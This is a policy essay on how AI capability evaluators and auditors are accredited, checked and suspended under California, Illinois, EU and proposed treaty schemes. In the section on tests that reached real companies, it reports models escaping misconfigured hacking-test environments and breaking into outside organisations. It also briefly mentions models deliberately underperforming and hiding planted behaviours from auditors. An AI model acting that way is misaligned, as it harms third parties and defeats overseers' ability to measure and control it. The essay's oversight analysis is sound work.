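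Legislators had considered a more ambitious scheme. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes a seven-member commission that would have written a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for AI systems. The draft also allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked. The enacted law has no commission or two-level standard and does not mention pilots, but it keeps the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may stop one another from writing a standard that suits only one of them, much as chemists from rival states keep one another in check when they mark each other's work. However, the companies may all prefer an easy standard, while the chemists share no comparable interest.

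The law states that developers don't need an audit by a designated organisation to build or release a system in California. They still have some reason to pay for one, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). This is doubtful, because Virginia's governor approved a bill on a framework for independent verification organisations in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

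### A register without an exam

AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by submitting its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of at most 500 words and a standard procedure for its audits. If the auditor claims its methods are accurate, it must explain why. The state publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

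A firm can register without showing that it can do the work. The law requires it to make sure that its teams have the necessary skills between them, but sets no examination to check this. The law also doesn't require accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, though this would be useful information for a customer.

The rules on independence are much more detailed. An auditor may not check its own work or have interests that would impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the previous 12 months. During an audit, nobody conducting it may negotiate for a job with the audited company. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version apparently lets them start as soon as the audit ends.

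Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, and they may not punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities. Both provisions address problems familiar from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory. The protection for employees is probably more useful than the record-keeping rule, because auditors hold their own records and a dishonest one could alter or destroy them.

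Licensed accountants are largely exempt from the reporting and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board also investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and their own standards do require competence. But an accountancy licence is not evidence that its holder can draw out a model's full ability.

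An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The process starts only when someone notices and reports misconduct.

Complaints are a weak check on competence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion in one audit out of five, and outsiders notice and report one in ten of those mistakes. If it does ten audits a year, it has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of going a year without a complaint. By comparison, the mediocre evaluator in the ten-model test sketched earlier would fail a single round almost half the time.

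### Illinois requires audits

Illinois has gone further than California by making outside checks compulsory for the largest developers. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires each of them to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the audits start in 2028.

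Each developer must publish a safety framework and keep it up to date. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects its systems and uses third-party evaluations. An outside evaluator may test the model, and an outside auditor then checks whether the developer has met its obligations. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to safety audits of frontier models, but a compliance audit is narrower than that phrase suggests. An auditor could correctly report that a developer ran every test it promised, even if the tests were poor and missed a dangerous ability.

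The developer also hires its own auditor. This is normal in company accounting, but it would be a serious weakness in a network that measured capabilities. Suppose five approved evaluators all test honestly, but differences in skill and method make their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest-scoring evaluator will on average be about 6 points below the group's mean. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could hire that evaluator every time. The OPCW avoids this because its Director-General picks the laboratories.

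Illinois will require its first audits a year before California opens its register. The register covers audits under California's laws, so a firm that works only on Illinois audits may never appear in it.

### Europe's experts

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator in some cases. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. The OPCW's Director-General has a similar power to choose laboratories, but chooses from a list of those that have recently passed the OPCW's tests.

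A separate, voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to bring in qualified external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. That exception is realistic while good evaluators are scarce. The scarcity also means a network would have to develop evaluators as well as test them, as the OPCW does for laboratories with its easier preparatory test and its twinning programme.

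### What evaluators and developers have promised

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has its own standard, AEF-1, on independence, access and transparency. Restricted access is probably why one team lost the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. Independence and transparency matter too, but an evaluator could have both, along with full access, and still get the wrong answer because it prompted the model badly.

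The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. The Forum's member companies use these assessments "where appropriate" and decide for themselves when that is the case.

Anthropic has called for stricter requirements. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a framework the company released in June 2026 would legally require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. This would prevent a developer from suppressing an unfavourable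 review, though the evaluator would still need to be competent enough to reach correct conclusions.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see much more than one who visits for two weeks before a release, including models that the company uses only internally. But an embedded evaluator would also depend on the company for daily access and might come to see things as the company does. The IAEA's on-site inspectors work under a comparable arrangement, but their employer is an international organisation, and a host state can't end their visits without consequences.

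Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored its auditor would break no law, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's anger.

### Which devices are missing

The next table compares the three schemes that accredit, designate or register evaluators or auditors by name.

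| | Singapore's AI TAP | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | AI Verify Foundation | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Status in October 2026 | First firms accredited | Criteria due by 2028 | Register due by 2029 |
| Organisation and staff | Track record, finances, capacity | Technical staff, qualifications | Auditor responsible for its own teams' skills |
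| Method | Checked against testing guidelines | Applicant submits its methods | Auditor submits its procedure |
| Independence | No check listed | Required | Required, in detail |
| Test with known answers | None listed | None required | None |
| Comparison between evaluators | None listed | None required | None |
| How approval ends | Expires after 12 months | Suspension or termination, procedure still to come | Removal after notice and a chance to respond |

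These schemes have two of the four devices that laboratory networks use, a version of accreditation and some provision for losing status. They lack the two that show whether results are right, which are proficiency tests and the split and control samples that check a laboratory's work in a real case.

These schemes may still be well designed for their own purposes. A bank that wants its chatbot tested can judge the report partly by whether the faults in it are real, and it can hire a different firm next time. A government that receives a rival's capability score can do neither, so it has to rely much more on evidence about the evaluator.

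These schemes also have little experience of withdrawing approval. California hasn't yet designated or registered anyone, and Singapore's first accreditations are too recent to have expired. Anti-doping laboratories had worked under WADA's supervision for years before outsiders could see how WADA would deal with a dishonest one. It will take at least a few years, and some unpopular decisions, before anyone can see how these schemes would deal with a dishonest evaluator.

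### Tests that reached real companies

Events in 2026 showed that an incompetent test can do damage as well as give a wrong score. To measure hacking ability, an evaluator lets a model attack practice targets in an environment that is meant to be isolated. Developers reported that in some evaluations the environment was misconfigured and the models reached the systems of outside companies. An outside testing firm had run some of these evaluations. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations in this way, in tests going back to April.

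These reports are good evidence that experienced organisations can get a basic part of the job wrong. They aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has published the total number of comparable tests. Three break-ins in 30 tests would be alarming, while three in 30,000 would suggest that most evaluators are careful. The reports also come from developers, who have an interest in how blame is divided between themselves and the firm. Other cases may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

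The incidents also don't show that the firm measured the models' abilities wrongly, because containing a model and scoring it accurately are different skills. A test with planted behaviours would not measure how well an evaluator contains models. An OPCW laboratory could likewise identify every chemical correctly and still store nerve agent carelessly. Accreditation is better suited to checking containment, because assessors can visit an evaluator and examine how it builds and isolates its test environments. Of the schemes in the table, only SB 813 explicitly lists cybersecurity lapses as a factor in deciding whether an organisation keeps its status.

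A network could also test containment directly. The organiser could give every evaluator the same set-up instructions, place a harmless decoy system just outside each test environment, and record whether anything from inside reached it. An evaluator whose environment let traffic through would fail, however accurate its scores were. The correct result would be known in advance, because nothing should reach the decoy, and the test would be easier to build than a set of altered models.

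Anthropic responded to the problems by temporarily halting external hacking evaluations. This was a reasonable precaution, and the closest thing so far to suspending an evaluator for poor work. But the company whose models were being tested made the decision. Under a treaty, a developer could use one evaluator's mistake as a reason to keep out all evaluators just when a new model was close to the threshold, so the power to suspend evaluators would have to belong to the network.

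## What institutional analysts propose and what critics answer

Researchers have proposed several bodies that could approve and suspend AI evaluators. Most of these designs are for regulators dealing with companies, so they address developers' objections more fully than rival governments' objections.

### Four proposals

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, propose a body of developers, independent evaluators and governments. It would certify evaluators for particular kinds of risk, such as biological weapons or hacking, and assign them to models, because letting developers choose their own evaluators would set off a race to the bottom. Several organisations would test each leading model, since the science is too uncertain to rely on one. Tests of models no larger than the previous generation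 would be more routine, leaving the best evaluators free for the newest models.

The second proposal covers only Europe. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose a group of independent experts within the institutions that the EU's AI Act created. The group would vet and approve outside evaluators, review their fitness perhaps once a year, and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including the EU's own. Its standards would require that others can reproduce a result and that different organisations can run the same test on their own computers, since any comparison between evaluators depends on both.

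Brundage and colleagues focus mainly on auditing whole companies, because an auditor can be right about one model and miss a riskier version elsewhere in the company. An audit at their lowest level of assurance takes a few weeks or months, while one at the third level requires a commitment of several years. They describe the highest level as "treaty-grade". They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would work to government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation.

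Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed plan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An oversight body would approve evaluators for defined categories of work, so an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically test AI systems' hacking abilities. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests run under ISO/IEC 17043, with some test cases hidden in their ordinary work where feasible. The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of finished evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet.

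| Proposal | Approval | Check on competence | Check on a particular result | Loss of status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Certificates by type of risk | Panels of experts | Several evaluators per model | Competition for a limited number of certificates |
| Paskov and colleagues | Vetting by the taskforce | Periodic review | Audit of methods and results | Possible after a review |
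| Brundage and colleagues | Accreditation in tiers | Independent analysis of audit quality | Auditors repeat some of the developer's own tests | Accreditation can be revoked |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Designation by category | Proficiency tests | Panel of other evaluators if a finding is contested | Designation can be revoked |

All four proposals adopt some form of accreditation, and most include a way to lose it. Kalkar and colleagues are the clearest about testing evaluators on cases with known answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest having several evaluators test one model, which is the nearest equivalent of a split sample. Control samples have no obvious counterpart, though Kalkar and colleagues' hidden test cases come close.

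Some people behind these proposals would work under the systems they propose. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, and two of Kalkar's co-authors run a project that provides evaluation methods. They know evaluation well, but they also have a reason to want more demand for it.

### Are the methods too young to standardise?

Critics can find support in the proposals themselves. Kalkar and colleagues say that the standards and institutions for establishing evaluators' competence do not yet exist. Paskov and colleagues cite work in which ten runs of the same science test gave noisy results.

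Both papers reply that standards can start small and change as the science improves. Kalkar and colleagues would begin by checking things like expertise and record-keeping, then require validated methods as they appear. If no reliable method existed for a question, the evaluator would have to say so.

The joint tests by government institutes partly support this reply. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes removed most of the gap between their maths scores by correcting software and settings. But in 2025 the same model did well on one set of hacking tasks and badly on another, and better procedure is no help in choosing which set is the right measure of hacking ability.

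Kalkar and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's competence from a method's validity. An evaluator can perfectly run a test that measures the wrong thing. A proficiency test won't reveal this, because everyone who follows the method gets the expected answer. Forensic science has addressed the problem with separate reviews of whether a method can support the claims experts base on it. An AI network would likewise have to decide whether a test measures hacking ability before deciding who could run it.

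The objection seems right about a network that tried to cover every danger at once. It is much weaker for tasks in which software can check whether the model succeeded. For now, the critics are right about hidden tendencies and models that deliberately do badly, because auditors often miss planted behaviours.

### Would approval protect weak methods and established firms?

Paskov and colleagues accept that extra procedures could deter new evaluators and discourage experiments with better methods. They also worry that standards could create a false sense of security. To address these problems, they propose updating the standards regularly, for example every twelve months, or sooner if someone raises a well-founded alarm. That may still be too slow. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a company could release six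 models between yearly updates.

An official test can also miss serious problems. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how NIST, the American standards institute, regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. For years it missed that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST began measuring this after outside researchers published their own audit. An AI agreement should therefore leave unapproved evaluators free to test models and publish their findings. Only approved evaluators' results could trigger obligations, but outsiders could still show that the official test was missing something.

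Proficiency tests favour established methods less than checklists do, because an evaluator with an unusual method can pass by getting the right answers. The test items can still become stale; for example, the OPCW's organisers used the same breakdown product of mustard gas in three consecutive tests.

Whether established firms benefit depends largely on how the network limits entry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would issue only a few certificates for each kind of risk, so that evaluators compete to develop better methods. This would be a mistake in a treaty network, because it could shut out a competent newcomer and governments would fight over the certificates. The OPCW, by contrast, lets laboratories from any member state take its tests. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside money for new entrants.

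### Capable evaluators are few and sit in few countries

In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only six outside organisations that tested leading models for large-scale risks, five American and one British. Government institutes have since increased the number of evaluators. Records compiled by Adan and colleagues show that eight of the International Network's ten members have run models in at least one joint exercise. But China is not a member, so the network could not currently supply evaluators from both the United States and China, the most important rivals in AI.

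Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. All depended on grants, free computing credits or other resources that ran out, and the African participants had a high degree of independence in only two. More computing power would not always have helped. One study of ultrasound scans from five African countries needed only a single consumer graphics card, yet European researchers designed it and did the analysis. Countries that want their own evaluators probably need permanent teams more than additional free credits.

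Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that existing evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about risk, which could become a "monoculture". Shared thinking weakens the case for using more than one evaluator. If two evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If they share the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 30 per cent. A second evaluator from a rival country is therefore useful for technical as well as political reasons.

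The reply to this objection is that a network can start small. The OPCW began with seven designated laboratories, and its treaty requires only two for each sample sent off site. But an AI network that used two evaluators at a time would have to guarantee each side a place. If six of its eight evaluators came from allied countries, a pair drawn at random would come entirely from that alliance 54 per cent of the time.

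Each side would also need a substitute evaluator. Four of the OPCW's 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026. If each side had one AI evaluator, and evaluators were suspended independently at the same rate, at least one side would be without an evaluator 26 per cent of the time. With two evaluators on each side, that would fall to 4 per cent.

### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

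Raji and colleagues warn that auditors in other fields have been compromised when the organisations they audit select, pay or employ them. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

Kalkar and colleagues would legally require developers to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have a similar aim and suggest fixed prices and hiding each evaluator's identity from the developer, though they doubt that anonymity would last in such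 a small field.

A common fund deals with payment but not access. The British institute lost access to an Anthropic model before its release even though it is a public body. To deal with this, Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator who could order disclosure. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. A treaty would need to specify what follows from such a report. If the model were left unregulated, a developer near the threshold could avoid regulation by refusing access. The treaty could instead treat the model as covered until the evaluators had enough evidence.

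Governments also put pressure on evaluators, and these proposals address that less thoroughly. Russia's sports ministry told the Moscow anti-doping laboratory which results to hide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Larger contributors have sometimes tried to gain more influence and have mostly failed. These voting rules protect the organisation, but a national evaluator whose own government wants a particular result needs a counterpart accountable to someone other than that government.

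### Can it work without a treaty and decades of science?

The OPCW and the IAEA have treaties, inspectors who can visit sites, and methods based on long-established chemistry and physics. AI evaluators have none of these, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues still use the IAEA as a precedent. Google DeepMind researchers had suggested that developers' own teams are best placed to test capabilities, with little outside involvement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that states admit IAEA inspectors to facilities that are just as sensitive, including some hardened against military attack.

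International nuclear inspections are a good answer to the claim that outsiders can never examine sensitive technology. But states admit the inspectors under agreements they have signed, and Iran and Syria have both delayed or refused access. The comparison shows that access is possible once governments have consented, but it doesn't show how to get their consent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain why partial membership would be a problem. A country can protect its own shoppers by banning falsely labelled organic food, whatever its neighbours do, but it can't protect itself in the same way from a dangerous AI model built in a country that stayed out. They warn that international organisations can become "zombies", which continue to exist but achieve little, when their best staff leave or member states use them for political ends.

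The lack of a treaty is less of an obstacle to preparation. The Swiss laboratory in Spiez has a record in the chemical weapons proficiency tests going back to 1996, the year before the treaty came into force. Governments had signed the treaty in 1993, so the chemists knew what they were preparing for. But they began before the political process was finished, and AI evaluators don't need to wait for that either.

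The lack of settled science is harder to overcome. A test for a nerve agent remains useful for decades, while a set of hacking tasks may be too easy within a year. An AI network would have to spend much more of its effort making and checking new tests, and an evaluator's past grades would be a weaker guide to how well it would handle the next model.

### A network built in stages

The following thought experiment combines parts of these proposals with OPCW and IAEA practice. Nobody has tried this design, and the figures are invented.

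The network would begin with unscored comparisons. Evaluators from rival states would agree on a protocol and run it on the same older open-weight models, with results that affect nobody's obligations. They would share their code and the models' answers, as the three institutes did in the 2024 pilot. These comparisons would record how much honest evaluators normally differ, much as the IAEA did for uranium measurements before it set its target values. The network would move on to scored comparisons once evaluators could explain most of their differences.

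The next stage would be scored tests with confidential results. The organiser would send out models whose abilities it had already measured thoroughly, along with some known to lack the ability being tested. States from both sides would hold sealed records of the right answers. Each evaluator would see its own grade, and the public would see only the distribution of grades. Confidentiality should make governments more willing to take part, since an early failure would not embarrass them. But a rival has no reason to trust an evaluator whose grades it can't see, so this stage should be short.

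The network would start designating evaluators and publishing their grades by name once at least two evaluators on each side had passed three tests with no more than one lapse. Designation would cover only one or two abilities for which software can check success, such as breaking into a protected practice system and retrieving a hidden string of text. It would not cover whether a model is honest or would disable its safeguards.

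For each real model, the network rather than the developer would choose two designated evaluators, one from each side. Each evaluator would record its plan before starting, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. It would also receive a control model under a code name, so that it could not tell which of the two was the real one. The control would have to be an unreleased model with similar abilities, because evaluators would recognise a famous one.

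Critics could fairly say this would take too long. The OPCW has spent almost ten years working towards an official test for biotoxins. But the unscored comparisons could begin now, because they don't require a treaty or any secret models. Until laboratories could be designated, an agreement would have to rely on a cruder limit, such as a cap on the computing used in training.

### When two designated evaluators disagree

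Suppose the agreement covers any model that succeeds on at least 50 per cent of a pool of hacking tasks. The home state's evaluator gives a new model 400 tasks and reports 45 per cent. The rival's evaluator draws another 400 tasks from the pool and reports 55 per cent. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 trials. The evaluators probably used different methods, or one of them made a mistake.

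Some obvious ways of settling a disagreement between two evaluators' scores work badly. Averaging the scores gives exactly 50 per cent, and would also reward whichever side exaggerated more. Taking the higher score would favour lucky results, and that score would be about 1.4 points too high on average even if both evaluators were equally good. Giving a third evaluator the casting vote would hand great power to whoever chose that evaluator.

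A better rule would make the evaluators use each other's methods:

1. The network checks that both evaluators tested the same model with the same safeguards, and that both scored the control correctly. It sets aside the result of any evaluator that failed the control, and a substitute from the same side takes over.
2. The evaluator with the higher score hands over its full method. Both evaluators run that method on 400 fresh tasks each, and only the fresh scores count.
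3. Both also run the method on a model known to lack the ability, in case the method teaches the skill instead of revealing it.
4. If the fresh scores differ by no more than chance would explain, the network combines them and the result decides.
5. If they differ by more, a third evaluator, which both sides accepted in advance, repeats the work from the stored records.

The rule uses the higher-scoring method because the threshold concerns what the model can do. If one method reliably gets the model to break into half the systems, a weaker method's failure doesn't show that the model can't. The protocol would already have set the computing budget and defined whether cheating by the model counts as success, so neither side could reopen those questions after seeing the scores.

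Suppose the home state's evaluator now gets 54 per cent with its rival's method, and the rival gets 55. The combined score is 54.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 51 to 58, so the model is covered. The home state could still reject the finding, but that would mean rejecting its own evaluator's score.

The fresh scores might instead be 50 and 52 per cent. The combined score would then be 51, with an interval from about 47.5 to 54.5, which includes the threshold. Four times as many tasks would halve the interval's width, but some models' results would still be inconclusive, so the agreement needs a rule for them. Obligations would begin at a combined score of about 53.5 per cent if inconclusive results leave a model uncovered, or about 46.5 per cent if they mean it is covered. In negotiating this rule, states would in effect be bargaining over a seven-point difference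 in the threshold. A compromise would be to apply lighter duties after an inconclusive result, such as protecting the weights from theft, and to test the next version early.

The most serious case is when evaluators still disagree after using the same method. If the home state's evaluator reported 44 per cent and the rival 55, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 500. The home state's evaluator might be under pressure to report a low score, or the rival might be inflating its own. Because both used the same method, they would no longer be arguing about who is better at prompting. A third evaluator could follow the same written steps and compare the stored answers to find out whose result it could reproduce. The network would suspend the evaluator whose result could not be reproduced until it had explained the error, and remove it if it had falsified the record.

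This procedure would take time, and each side could exploit the delay. A developer might release the model while the evaluators were working, or a rival might dispute every close result to hold up a competitor. The agreement could allow a dispute only when the two evaluators had reached opposite verdicts, limit it to a few weeks, and bar wider release until it ended. If the third evaluator missed the deadline, the rule for draws would apply.
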